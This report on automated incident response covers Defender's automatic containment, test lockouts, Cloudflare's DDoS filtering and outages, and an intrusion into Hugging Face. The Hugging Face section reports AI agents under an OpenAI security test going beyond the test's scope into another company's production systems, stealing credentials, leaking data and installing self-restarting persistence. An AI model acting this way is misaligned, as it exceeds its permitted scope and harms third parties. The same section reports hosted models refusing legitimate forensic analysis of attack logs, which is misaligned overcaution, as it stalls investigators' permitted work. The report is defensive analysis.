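Each isolation also ends automatically after a set period. Microsoft presents this as protection against long disruption. If a healthy laptop is isolated by mistake and nobody notices, the employee eventually gets back online, but an infected laptop gets back online too. The organisation therefore has until the deadline to confirm that the machine should stay off the network. Microsoft's overview and its QNET post don't give the length of the period, so a SOC that isn't staffed at weekends would need to find out whether an isolation that starts on Friday lasts until Monday.

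Releasing a machine isolated by mistake could take much longer than the click suggests. On Windows the employee sees a message about the isolation, but on macOS and Linux the network just seems broken, so the help desk may start by looking for a faulty cable. If a laptop sends all its traffic through a company VPN, an encrypted tunnel to the office, isolation cuts the tunnel and with it the link to Defender, so the release command presumably can't get through. Microsoft offers a script that forcibly releases an unresponsive machine if the machine has the necessary Windows updates. None of Microsoft's published cases involves a mistaken isolation, so they don't show how long release takes in practice.

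Defender's actions can also be reversed by accident. Some companies run a program to make sure every current employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that such a program could re-enable an account during an attack, just after Defender disabled it.

### Workstations but not servers

Automatic isolation applies only to employees' workstations that run Defender. The most important servers get a narrower restriction. On domain controllers, which manage the accounts and logins on a Windows network, Defender restricts only the network functions the attacker is using and leaves the essential ones running, according to *Automatic attack disruption*, a post for Microsoft by Sharon (2025). A mistaken restriction therefore does less harm, but the attacker may keep some access to the server.

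Microsoft released automatic isolation as a preview in May 2026, and iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* described it as a trial. Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender XDR Updates & Release Notes*, a partial list of announcements up to 26 November 2026, lists no general release, so the feature is probably still in preview. Device containment and user containment have been in use for much longer, and most of Microsoft's experience of acting without approval comes from them.

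### Restricting accounts before an attacker uses them

Isolation and containment respond to what an attacker has already done. Predictive shielding, a newer part of attack disruption, restricts accounts the attacker has probably stolen but not yet used. When Defender detects login credential theft on a machine, it identifies the powerful accounts recently active there and restricts those as well.

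Microsoft describes its use in an attack on a public-sector organisation in 2025. In June the attacker broke in through a flaw in a web server and stole credentials from it. Within 24 hours the attacker reached a domain controller and copied the credentials of the entire network. Defender blocked an administrator's account when the attacker misused it, but by then the attacker had many others. When the attacker returned weeks later, Defender blocked several more accounts, and the attacker began trying passwords across the network. Because employees had reused passwords, this gave the attacker access to at least 14 servers.

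Microsoft switched on predictive shielding partway through the attack. Defender then began restricting accounts that had merely been active on the compromised machines, including one of the organisation's most powerful accounts, which the attacker had not yet used. The attacker broke into three more servers to look for fresh credentials, kept losing access, and gave up on 28 July.

Unlike QNET's case, this one allows a comparison of before and after the switch. But it is still one attack, and the organisation's own staff may have been closing off the attacker's routes in the same weeks. Not every restriction came early, either. After the switch, the attacker operated for a time with the rights of a Schema Admin, who can change the structure of the whole account directory, and then reached the servers that synchronise accounts with Microsoft's cloud. Defender did not contain the account used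 for that step until afterwards.

Precision is harder to measure for this kind of action. An analyst can examine an isolated laptop for malware. But if Defender restricts an account and the attacker never uses it, the restriction may have prevented the abuse, or the attacker may never have had the password. The 99% figure for containment therefore can't be assumed to apply to predictive shielding. Mistakes could also do more harm, since the exposed accounts often belong to administrators, whom the organisation needs during an attack. Microsoft nevertheless moved the restriction of exposed accounts from preview to general release in March 2026.

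In November 2026 Microsoft applied the same idea to software flaws. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) post on Defender and Sentinel, its log-analysis product, announced a preview of vulnerability shielding, which restricts systems with a known flaw until staff can install the patch. It is on by default, and during an attack it applies the restrictions without asking. Microsoft's example is a database server, a type of machine that automatic isolation still doesn't cover.

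## Two experiments in which automatic containment caused the disruption

In two experiments from May and June 2026, both run outside Microsoft, Defender reacted to the kind of behaviour it is designed to counter, but its reaction disrupted people more than the simulated attack did. In the cases Microsoft has published, by contrast, attack disruption stops an intruder.

### Eighteen accounts, all disabled

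*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) is a student paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. It describes how an attacker could turn automatic containment against the company using it. The attacker behaves in a way that the software classifies as an attack with high confidence, and the software then shuts out the company's own staff.

To test this, Enriquez built a small company network with 18 users, partly on local servers and partly in Microsoft's cloud, and imitated an intruder working by hand through several accounts. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), once Defender's confidence passed its threshold, it disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, which controls the others. This locked everyone out of the domain, including the person who would normally have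 restored access.

Each of the 18 actions is easy to defend on its own, because the account showed signs of misuse and disabling a misused account is the right response. Each could also count as correct in a precision figure, so a company could record 100% precision even if all its accounts were disabled. Enriquez criticizes such systems because they "do not consistently account for system-level impact in their enforcement decisions". In this network, at least, no check on how many accounts would remain, or on whether any of them could re-enable the others, stopped Defender in time.

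The threshold F / (F + G) also leaves out the disruption caused by containing a target that really is compromised. This is reasonable for one account in 18, since an administrator can restore it in minutes. But disabling the last administrator makes all the earlier actions more disruptive too, because every account then stays disabled until someone regains control of the domain. An agent that estimates the disruption for each of the 18 accounts separately and adds up the results will get a total that is much too low.

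Defender disabled accounts in this test. CSO Online presented the finding as a risk of automatic device isolation, a different action that Microsoft had just begun to preview. Disabling accounts is already in general release, so the problem concerns many more organisations than the preview does.

A Microsoft spokesperson declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should keep attack disruption on, because opting out "materially increases risk" and a few extra minutes can matter a great deal in some attacks. The spokesperson said that customers who want more control should adjust automation levels and exemptions selectively, and that customers can reverse any automatic action at any time. Reversing an action requires someone with the necessary rights who can still sign in.

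Johannes Ullrich, the dean of research at SANS, largely agreed with this advice. He thinks automatic response matters most to organisations whose security teams lack resources, but says it needs careful tuning, because attackers can otherwise delay the response by disabling administrators' accounts. But a team too small to watch its alerts probably hasn't tuned the software either, and attack disruption is on by default.

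A single test on 18 accounts shows that a total lockout can happen, but not how often one would happen or how a large network would fare. In a company of 5,000 people, an intruder would have to misuse thousands of accounts convincingly to get the same result, and an intruder with that much access has simpler ways to do harm. Ullrich's version is more worrying because it needs far fewer accounts. Even a large company may have only a handful of domain administrators, and a ransomware gang would gain a lot from locking them out for an hour.

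### An emergency that the defence had caused

Enriquez also describes a real incident from spring 2025. An employee fell for a phishing message and typed a password into a malicious website. Defender detected this and, within minutes, disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several managed devices.

The security analysts didn't realise that Defender was imposing the restrictions. They took them as signs that an intruder was moving through the network or that a compromise was already widespread, and started an emergency escalation that involved the organisation's security leadership. The escalation ended when further investigation showed that the restrictions came from Defender.

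The containment was justified because someone had stolen a password, and Enriquez counts its speed as a success. The review that was supposed to follow failed. Under act-then-review, people can reverse a mistaken action only if they know the software took it. Analysts who believe they are watching an attacker have no reason to look for a release button and may well contain more accounts by hand.

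People who don't know what the software is doing can also undo its correct actions. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested defensive agents on a practice network. When an agent switched off a machine, the network's users switched it back on.

Defender labels its automatic actions. The incident page shows a tag and a banner, and Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, a help page that seems to date from about 2024, also describes labels on suspended users and contained devices. The tags also appear in email notifications for staff who subscribe to them. So in the spring of 2025, anyone who opened the right incident page could probably have found the explanation, but an analyst who starts from a failed login in another system's log might never open that page. Microsoft now also adds "attack disruption"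 to the titles of affected incidents when other software retrieves them, which helps analysts who are looking at incidents rather than individual logins.

Another obstacle is that many staff have never seen an automatic containment. In January 2025, a few months before Enriquez's incident, an administrator posted *AIR (Automated Investigation and Response) disables user in Active Directory* (redherring, 2025) on Microsoft's user forum. The post says that Defender had correctly identified a phishing attack and disabled the victim's account. The administrator's organisation had never seen it do that and wanted to know whether the feature was new, but its staff at least knew which software had acted. A company could avoid the surprise by disabling a test account during a drill and asking analysts to work out what had disabled it.

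### Test runs that came back nearly empty

The second experiment triggered automatic containment by accident. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) wanted to measure how well AI agents choose security settings for Defender. They work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, a program that runs penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). Their lab had seven Windows machines and one Linux machine. NodeZero attacked the lab, an AI agent adjusted the settings, and NodeZero attacked again. They left Defender's own automation at its default level of full automation.

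In early trials, Defender's automatic responses caused several runs in a row to produce almost no data. Alerts left over from one test raised the machines' risk ratings, and Defender then acted against the next test by containing user accounts, isolating machines and stopping NodeZero from stealing credentials or moving between machines.

The alarms were correct, because NodeZero was attacking the network. There was no reason for Defender to treat an authorised attack differently from any other. Old alerts also made the next containment more likely, which is a more general problem. Companies leave many alerts uninvestigated, and a backlog may hide attacks and also change how readily the software acts.

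Prinos and Brush could see what Defender had done, but Defender does not show operators how its classifier decided to contain a particular user. In a test on 18 May, Defender blocked contained users 111 times. Two days later, with the same settings, it did so 991 times, and some blocks were of kinds that had not appeared before. Microsoft may have changed something on its side, or alerts from the tests in between may have built up, but an operator has no direct way to find out which.

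Nearly all the blocking came from this automation. Across the eight trials, it accounts for 4,707 recorded blocks, compared with 51 from the rules that the AI agents had switched on. The count of 51 is somewhat too low, because Defender reports repeated blocks by those rules only once an hour for each process, but the agents still controlled only a small part of what the software did.

In the later tests, the thousands of blocks came from Defender containing essentially one account, the one NodeZero first used to get in, and repeatedly refusing its connections. Something similar may have misled the analysts in the 2025 incident, since one restricted account can leave traces on every machine it tries to reach.

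This result is also a reason not to generalise from Enriquez's lockout. NodeZero used several other accounts, including administrators', which Defender did not restrict. The same product disabled every account in one small network and restricted a single account in another, so an organisation has little basis for predicting what it would do in theirs. The second outcome isn't obviously safer, because the attacker could still use administrator accounts.

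To get usable data, Prinos and Brush had to undo Defender's actions between tests. Their software closed old alerts, released isolated machines and reset the risk ratings. A person had to release contained users by hand in the Defender portal, because Microsoft provided no programming interface for it. The initial tests, before the full clean-up was introduced, had 111 and 991 blocks. The counts afterwards were 2 and 71, and Prinos and Brush attribute the drop to the clean-up. One later test still had more than 900 blocks, so clearing the backlog did not make Defender predictable. These results come from one lab, one attacking program and one vendor's product.

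### Limits on how much an agent can contain at once

The most direct answer to Enriquez's lockout is to cap how much can be contained at once. Some products already have such a cap for machines. Palo Alto Networks' *Automation settings* (2024) describes an optional setting in Cortex XDR that lets an administrator limit how many endpoints automatic rules may isolate within a given number of hours. An add-on from TheHive Project, which makes open-source incident-response software, by default rejects requests to isolate more than one endpoint. Microsoft's overview of attack disruption mentions no cap. There seems to be no published test of how well a cap works during an attack.

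Neither of these limits would have helped in Enriquez's network, because they count machines and Defender was disabling accounts. A limit of three accounts an hour would have left 15 working after the first batch, but none after five hours. The agent would therefore have to alert a person when it reached the limit and get approval before containing anything else. Attackers could also use up the limit with a few conspicuous decoys before starting the real attack. A separate, stricter limit for administrators would at least keep decoys among ordinary accounts from affecting whether anyone can still run the network.

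Requiring more confidence before each action may prevent some ordinary errors, but it is not enough against a deliberate attacker. In Enriquez's test, Defender's confidence was already high, and a higher threshold would only have required the attacker to be more convincing.

### Accounts the agent must not disable

An organisation can also keep an emergency administrator account that the agent cannot disable. The practice-network study shows why some accounts need this protection. Its agents could at first remove user accounts, but the simulated attacker mostly took over root, the account with full control of a machine, and removing root broke the machine.

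Microsoft generally advises against exemptions from automated responses, but *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* gives sensitive accounts as an example of what a customer might exempt. The exemption doesn't cover responses triggered by custom detections, which are rules that customers write themselves. An exempt account is also the most useful one for an attacker to steal. It is safest if nobody uses it for normal work, so that any login is a reason to wake someone up.

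Defender already accounts for a target's importance, but it does so by acting sooner on important machines. DorFenigshtein (2025) explains in Microsoft's *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity* that the software responds to weaker signals on machines such as domain controllers, because they have little routine activity and an odd event there is more likely to be an attack. Microsoft says this approach disrupted attacks several days earlier in 40% of the incidents where it was used.

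Enriquez calls for "privilege-aware safeguards", which would make a target's importance a reason for caution. Both positions fit the cost formula, since a more important target raises both the harm from a mistaken containment (F) and the damage from delay (G), so the threshold can move either way. For administrator accounts, the decision depends heavily on whether another account remains that can reverse the action, so weak evidence may justify disabling one of five administrators but not the last one remaining.

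### Release as fast as containment

Prinos and Brush's clean-up software comes closest to a test of fast release, and it worked for machines but not for users. Releasing a user takes a few clicks in the portal, which is only a nuisance in a lab with one contained account. But if each release took two minutes, one person would need ten hours to release 300 accounts that the security software had contained in minutes.

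Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose that staff rehearse undoing every reversible action. If a rehearsal fails or takes longer than the organisation allows, the agent loses its authority to take that action on its own until staff pass a new test. Kang, Yun and Choi also want at least two independent ways to halt the agent, and they would not let it revoke credentials across a whole organisation by itself. They worked through a mistaken isolation and a mass lockout on paper to show how an auditor would apply the rules, but did not test the rules in a working SOC.

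In a rehearsal of this kind, the staff would have discovered that the user-release function was missing before anyone needed it. To cover Enriquez's case as well, they would have to start the exercise with their usual administrator accounts already disabled.

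## Hugging Face, July 2026: an intrusion for which no one was paged

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. During the tests the models, working as agents, reached the production systems that run the live service of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Containment didn't begin until people acted, and for much of a weekend those people didn't know there was an intrusion.

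### From the first leak to the last command

Hugging Face gave its first account on 16 July, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It gave a detailed account on 27 July, and *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* excerpts it. OpenAI later published a log from the attacking side. The table combines these sources and takes some times from *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a summary of the 27 July account by the security vendor Intelliway.

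| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, 02:28 | First recorded action, still outside Hugging Face |
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face machine that processes datasets returns internal data, including credentials |
| Saturday, 16:07 | The agents run their first command on such a machine |
| Saturday, 19:53 | They gain full control of machines in a cluster |
| Saturday, 20:23 | They read a file of 136 production keys |
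| Saturday, 21:23 | They join the company's private network with a stolen VPN key |
| Saturday, 22:43 | They obtain administrator rights across several clusters |
| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | They download private source code |
| Monday, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after the security team has cut network access |

The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert or when a person first looked at one. Hugging Face wrote on a Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that people got involved on Monday, or on Sunday at the earliest. If it was Monday, the agents had been running commands for about 32 hours by then.

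Once the security team began work, it identified the dataset software as the entry point, shut it down and cut internal network access, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026). The last recorded action came 46 hours after the first command.

Recovery took longer. By 16 July Hugging Face had fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. It rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, staff struggled to tell leftover test code from rootkits (malware that hides deep in a system), so they rebuilt any machine they had doubts about.

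### Figures that don't seem to match

The best estimate of the number of attacker actions is about 17,600, but this counts only the actions Hugging Face could recover, and the true total may be higher. Hugging Face reported more than 17,000 in its disclosure and gave the more exact figure, from the same logs, eleven days later. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613. SANS gives an approximate figure of 20,000, which it took from a debrief with the company.

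Not all of those actions hit Hugging Face. The agents carried out 4,914 of them on Thursday and Friday, before they got in, and about 12,700 over the three days they were inside, including 7,677 on Saturday.

The two durations are easier to reconcile because they cover different periods. The whole campaign lasted four and a half days, from the first action on Thursday to the last on Monday. The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half of those days, counting from the first leak on Saturday.

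Intelliway also reports that the agents needed 4 hours 53 minutes to get from their first foothold to full control of cluster machines. Counting back from 19:53 puts the foothold at 15:00, but OpenAI's log has no event at that time. At 15:04 the agents were preparing a second way to leak data, and they ran no command until 16:07. By these logs, they gained full control 3 hours 46 minutes after the first command and 15 hours 15 minutes after the first leak. The reported figure is plausible, but it depends on what counts as a foothold. The longest interval is the most relevant to a defender, because a machine that leaks its own credentials already needs containing.

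Even the shortest interval is nearly eight times the 28.7 minutes that Canale's simulated analysts took to review an attack. An analyst who got a call at 16:07 on Saturday could have worked at an ordinary pace and still stopped the agents before they controlled the cluster machines. So this case is poor evidence that attacks have become too fast for human approval.

### An alert at the wrong severity

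Security software usually gives each alert a severity. A low-severity alert waits in a queue until someone opens it, while a high-severity alert pages the person on call, which means it rings their phone at any hour.

Hugging Face's monitoring tools picked up signs of the intrusion, and a language model sorted through and connected them. But the system rated the result too low to page anyone, according to ZenML. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, calls this "an escalation bug, not a blind spot". Noze disagrees and says the signals were never connected during the attack. In its own disclosure, Hugging Face says that correlating the signals flagged the compromise, which supports the first account.

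The low rating is understandable. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, writes for SANS that the early probes were low-confidence events, each below the threshold for escalation. Processing strangers' datasets also produces a lot of odd but harmless activity. But once software has linked several weak signals into one probable intrusion, the combined alert should have a higher rating than any single signal.

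Hugging Face now pages a responder within minutes for any high-severity signal, on any day of the week. That change alone wouldn't have helped here, because the alert wasn't rated high-severity. According to ZenML, Hugging Face also changed its ratings so that certain kinds of behaviour now trigger a critical alert.

Paging someone is also much less disruptive than isolating a server, so it should need much less evidence. Suppose a false page costs $500 in overtime and lost sleep, and an attacker left alone until Monday does $300,000 of damage. By the formula F / (F + G), the page is worth sending if at least one such alert in 600 is real. These figures are invented, and people who get hundreds of false pages stop answering them, but a weekend alert about a probable intrusion should meet such a low threshold.

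Reaching a person doesn't guarantee quick containment, though, as OpenAI's side of the incident shows. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the scan to the security test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On Sunday 19 July, another alert came at 12:03 UTC about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, the agents had read 956 stored secrets and taken full control of one of the underlying machines.

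### What software could have contained by itself

The answers here are inferences from the published times. Nobody has tested them, and it isn't clear which signals Hugging Face's tools had raised at each point.

The best opportunity was probably at 16:07 on Saturday, when a machine that should only convert datasets ran a system command, which security software can recognise as unusual. Elastic says its existing rules watch for the kinds of behaviour seen in this intrusion, but it sells those rules and made the comparison afterwards.

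An automatic response could have isolated that one machine, cutting off the agents' control program, which checked a public dataset for new instructions every five seconds. But the agents could have uploaded another malicious dataset and taken over another machine, and they eventually ran code on 41. Pausing all dataset processing would have worked better. The agents' outside base had no direct connection to Hugging Face's clusters, so a pause would have closed their main route almost four hours before they controlled the cluster machines. If the alert had been false, users would have lost some dataset features until someone restarted the software, which seems a tolerable mistake on a weekend.

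A pause would have left the stolen credentials usable. The agents had been collecting credentials since 04:38, and at 17:33 they used some of the company's temporary cloud credentials from outside addresses. Software could have revoked credentials used this way, but Hugging Face added a tool to flag such use only after the incident, so there may well have been no alert to trigger the revocation. Revoking them would also have made only a modest difference, since the cloud provider's permission settings blocked every change the agents tried to make.

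The agents used the stolen VPN key to enrol temporary machines in the company's private network 181 times over the campaign, each time under a random name. A rule that disabled a key after a few unexpected enrolments could have blocked the route they later used to download source code. The key belonged to the automated system that builds and tests software, so disabling it by mistake would have stopped that work until staff issued a new one.

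By Saturday night the agents had set up programs on eleven machines that restarted one another, so a narrow response would no longer have been enough. According to Hatagale, deleting the programs would not have stopped them. Software would have had to isolate all eleven machines at about the same time, and a cap on automatic isolations could have stopped the software partway through.

Some defences did work without anyone watching, because people had set them up in advance. Intelliway counts 84 refused requests to the company's credential store. A managed database rejected the agents' connection because their address wasn't on its list of allowed addresses, and another rule blocked a malicious script in the software-building system. These defences blocked things that no outsider should be doing at any time, so nobody had to rate an alert or decide whether an attack was under way before they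 took effect.

### Reconstructing the attack with language models

Hugging Face also ran language models over the log of more than 17,000 events to build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this first reconstruction took hours instead of the usual days. The detailed timeline came out two weeks after containment.

Hugging Face first tried to do the work with commercial models hosted by other companies, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hatagale, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and they refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving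 the company.

The agents had scrambled much of what they stole, but they left the key in their logs. With GLM-5.2's help, Hugging Face recovered the key and found about four times as many exposed secrets as a plain search had. A team that relied on the plain search would have replaced only about a quarter of those secrets and left the rest usable.

The refusals delayed an investigation. Similar refusals could do more harm if a defence relies on a hosted model to decide whether to isolate a machine, because the model might refuse to read alerts that contain attack code. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body that published the post-mortem, advises companies to test beforehand whether their model will analyse malicious code, and to have a downloadable model ready.

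### Two attacks with less time to respond

Sysdig, a cloud-security company, reported an intrusion on 10 May 2026 that left defenders much less time. The attacker broke into a public server running Marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code. An AI agent then took over and used cloud credentials from that server to obtain a login key for a second server, which it used to copy an entire internal database.

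The whole attack took less than an hour, and the final stage, including the copying, took less than two minutes. An analyst alerted at the first break-in might barely have finished reviewing the alert in time. If the first alert had come at the final stage, even the 128 seconds that Defender took at QNET would have been too long. The agent spread 12 requests to the cloud provider over 11 addresses in 22 seconds, so a rule that limits requests per address would have counted only one or two from each.

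Sysdig's other case is a ransomware operation it named JadePuffer, in which it says an AI agent carried out an extortion attack on a company's live database server. The case is best known for a much shorter time, the 31 seconds the agent took to get from a failed login to a working fix. That was only one step in the attack, so a defender can't infer from it how long the whole response can take, but it does show that a partial block may delay an agent only briefly. When Defender contained a stolen account at the industrial engineering company in 2023, the human attackers tried other accounts later the same day. Against an agent like JadePuffer's, a defender who blocks one account may have half a minute to find the others.

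Hugging Face was fortunate that its intruders just wanted the answers to a test. The only customer content they reached was in five datasets of solutions. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that JadePuffer's operator, by contrast, has since deployed ransomware built to destroy AI models, which Hugging Face stores for its customers. An attacker with that aim and the same 46 hours could have done damage that rebuilding from clean copies would not repair, unless Hugging Face or its customers had backups the attacker could not reach.

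## Network floods that end before anyone can respond

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send so much traffic to a website or network that it can't serve its real users. Most of the machines belong to people who don't know that an attacker controls them. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted long enough for a person to stop it, but some floods last less than a minute, so an agent that waited for approval would act too late to stop them.

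Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than 20% of the web, filters out these floods automatically within a few seconds. Its outage in November 2025 shows the risk of distributing other changes just as quickly.

### How short the attacks are

The largest publicly disclosed attack reached 31.4 terabits per second and lasted 35 seconds, according to Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*. Security Affairs' *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare* links it to Aisuru/Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices. In December 2025, a campaign by the same network peaked at 24 terabits per second, according to CyberInsider. Cloudflare's two reports on 2026 describe no larger attack, so the record probably still stands.

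Attacks of that size are rare. In its third-quarter report, Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million attacks on the network layer, which carries raw packets of data. Only 251 exceeded 1 terabit per second, and about 98% stayed below 1 gigabit per second, but 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm an ordinary server.

In the same quarter, 96% of network-layer attacks ended in under ten minutes. Cloudflare (2026) puts the share at 90.6% for the first half of the year and concludes in its half-year report that there is "no practical window for human intervention". That is plainly true of a 35-second attack, but less obviously true of a nine-minute one, since an engineer already at a desk might block the last few minutes of it. Cloudflare sells automatic protection, so it has a reason to treat the two alike.

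The number of attacks is a stronger argument than their brevity against requiring a person to approve each response. Cloudflare blocked about 8,200 attacks an hour in the third quarter, and even the 4% that lasted longer than ten minutes come to nearly 8,000 a day.

The durations also depend on how Cloudflare measures them. According to Cloudflare's *FAQ*, an attack starts when the software installs a blocking rule and ends when no more traffic matches it. This leaves out the time before detection, and an attack might count as two short ones if the attacker changes the traffic halfway through. Cloudflare says that even a brief burst can cause routing problems and application failures that take hours or days to fix, so a short delay can do much more harm than the length of the attack suggests.

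### From a packet sample to a temporary rule

*Defending the Internet* (Yoachimik, 2025) explains how Cloudflare's software stopped an attack on a hosting provider in May 2025. The attack peaked at 7.3 terabits per second, a record at the time, and delivered 37.4 terabytes in 45 seconds. The average was about 6.6 terabits per second, close to the peak, so the flood can't have built up slowly enough to give much warning. The traffic came from more than 122,000 addresses in 161 countries.

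Cloudflare's data centres all advertise the same internet address for a customer, so each packet goes to a nearby data centre. This split the flood among 477 of them. If the split had been even, each would have received about 15 gigabits per second at the peak.

Software on each server then copies a sample of the arriving packets and analyzes the copies, which avoids delaying legitimate traffic. A program called dosd looks for features that the suspicious packets share, such as their protocol or destination port. It tries several combinations of features, called fingerprints, and counts how many samples match each one, to find a fingerprint that matches the attack but not the customer's real traffic. Cloudflare's *How DDoS protection works* gives the example of an attack from many addresses, so the software leaves the source address out of the fingerprint.

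Once enough samples match, the software turns the best fingerprint into a rule, and the server drops every packet that fits. The threshold prevents the software from blocking traffic because of a few odd packets. Each server acts independently but sends its leading fingerprints to others in the same data centre and around the world. Cloudflare explains that a central version of dosd also receives samples from every data centre and can send out its own instructions, which helps against attacks spread across the whole network. When traffic stops matching a rule, the rule expires.

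Cloudflare states that detection and blocking take up to three seconds on average, and that two more specialised systems act immediately. With a three-second delay, the last 32 seconds of a 35-second attack would be blocked. Microsoft Defender took 128 seconds at QNET, mostly to determine whether a few odd events belonged to one attack. A flood is easier to recognise because its volume is evidence and it supplies thousands of packets to compare.

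Nobody at Cloudflare intervened in the May attack, and it didn't trigger an alert. On the ten-level scale of automation, this is roughly level 9, where the system informs a person only if it finds that necessary.

### What people decide beforehand

People still set limits on what the software does. A customer can choose one of four sensitivity levels, from High, the default, to Essentially Off. The higher the sensitivity, the less suspicious traffic it takes to trigger a rule. For attacks on websites, the customer can replace blocking with a challenge, a test that a visitor must pass to continue. If a rule blocks a company's own mobile app, the company can lower that rule's sensitivity, and customers on the most expensive plan can make an exception for just the app's traffic.

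Enterprise customers can also choose to log suspicious traffic without blocking it. Cloudflare advises them to start this way, check what the rules would have blocked, and adjust them before turning on blocking. Customers on cheaper plans don't have the log option, so their protection blocks traffic from the start, and they may not discover a bad rule until it blocks real visitors.

On Cloudflare's most expensive plan, a customer can block traffic at low sensitivity and log it at high sensitivity, to see what a stricter setting would have caught. The company's *Override examples* warns against putting the logging instruction first, because it would then catch all the traffic that either setting would match. The software would never reach the instruction to block, so it would only log traffic that it should have blocked.

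Customers can't completely opt out of blocking. Cloudflare's *Parameters* explains that the company will still block an extremely large attack on a customer who has chosen Essentially Off or Log, because such an attack also threatens Cloudflare's own network.

### What a mistaken rule costs

A mistaken flood rule usually does less harm than mistakenly isolating a machine. Isolation cuts nearly all of the machine's connections, while a flood rule drops only the packets that match its fingerprint and expires on its own. This makes F, the harm from a mistaken action, small, so the software can reasonably act on weaker evidence. Cloudflare's software applies strict blocking for high-confidence rules and milder measures, such as challenges, for the rest.

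The automatic expiry has a weakness, because a rule lasts as long as traffic keeps matching it. A rule created by mistake during a sudden rush of customers should disappear when the rush ends. But if a rule matches an old application that normally sends oddly formed requests all day, it may stay in place until a person notices. That person then has to find the rule in the dashboard and lower its sensitivity or switch it to logging. The change takes effect within one or two minutes, so most of the release time would probably be spent noticing the mistake.

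A rule that looks narrow to an engineer can still affect many users. Yoachimik warns that aggressive filtering of UDP, a common way of sending data, can disrupt internet calls, video conferences and online games. Limits on requests from a single address can also block many people, because a university or internet provider may put all of them behind one address.

Cloudflare acknowledges in its documentation that blocking legitimate traffic can cause outages, but gives no rate for such mistakes. Its incident notices record false positives from other automatic defences. In one, Cloudflare said that a rule against attacks on the program Apache Camel might be producing false positives. Customers could switch the rule to logging, and Cloudflare then disabled it for everyone. On 3 June 2026, Cloudflare was investigating reports that its software had given some legitimate requests the wrong bot score,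 an estimate of whether a request comes from a program or a person. Real visitors may have been challenged or blocked as a result, according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Bot Management* (2026). Neither notice gives the number of people affected.

### The outage of 18 November 2025

Bot scores were also involved in a much larger failure. A machine-learning model calculates the scores from a list of traits. Cloudflare's systems regenerated this list every five minutes and sent it to every machine on its network, because the people who run malicious bots change their methods quickly.

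According to the account Cloudflare (2025) published on the day of the outage, staff changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC, and the query that built the list of traits began returning duplicate entries. The list normally had about 60 traits, and the software that used it had a limit of 200. Cloudflare says the file containing the list doubled in size, but the list would have to more than triple to exceed the limit, so the increase was probably larger. When the oversized file arrived, the software failed instead of continuing with the previous one.

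Visitors to many websites saw error pages. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring service, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected. An older version of Cloudflare's software kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers on that version who used the scores to block bots would have blocked many real visitors.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers first saw errors, and staff began investigating a minute later. They initially suspected a huge DDoS attack. Only part of the database had received the permission change, so each new file might be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, also happened to go down. In the internal chat, staff worried that the Aisuru attacks were continuing. The analysts in Enriquez's incident had similarly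 mistaken Defender's restrictions for the work of an intruder.

Staff stopped the distribution of new files at 14:24, nearly three hours after the first errors. Once they knew what to repair, they worked quickly, and by 14:30 they had sent out an old, working file and most traffic was flowing again. In a later post, Cloudflare said the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, which is hard to reconcile with this timeline.

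During the failure, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare bot check that had stopped working. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan it published in December, adds that the company's own security systems kept staff from tools they needed to fix the problem.

A flood rule that arrives a minute late may be useless, but the list of traits was much less urgent. If Cloudflare had spent half an hour testing each new list on a small part of its network, the other machines would have used a slightly outdated one in the meantime. According to the recovery plan, near-instant distribution is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

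### Slower distribution and an off switch that failed

After the November outage, Cloudflare promised more global off switches, which let staff disable a faulty feature everywhere at once. On 5 December, before Cloudflare had finished its other improvements, an existing off switch caused a second outage. Staff were hurrying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and used the switch to disable an internal test that was getting in the way. Cloudflare (2025) explains that nobody had ever applied the switch to a rule of that type, and doing so exposed an old bug. The change reached the whole network within seconds, and websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

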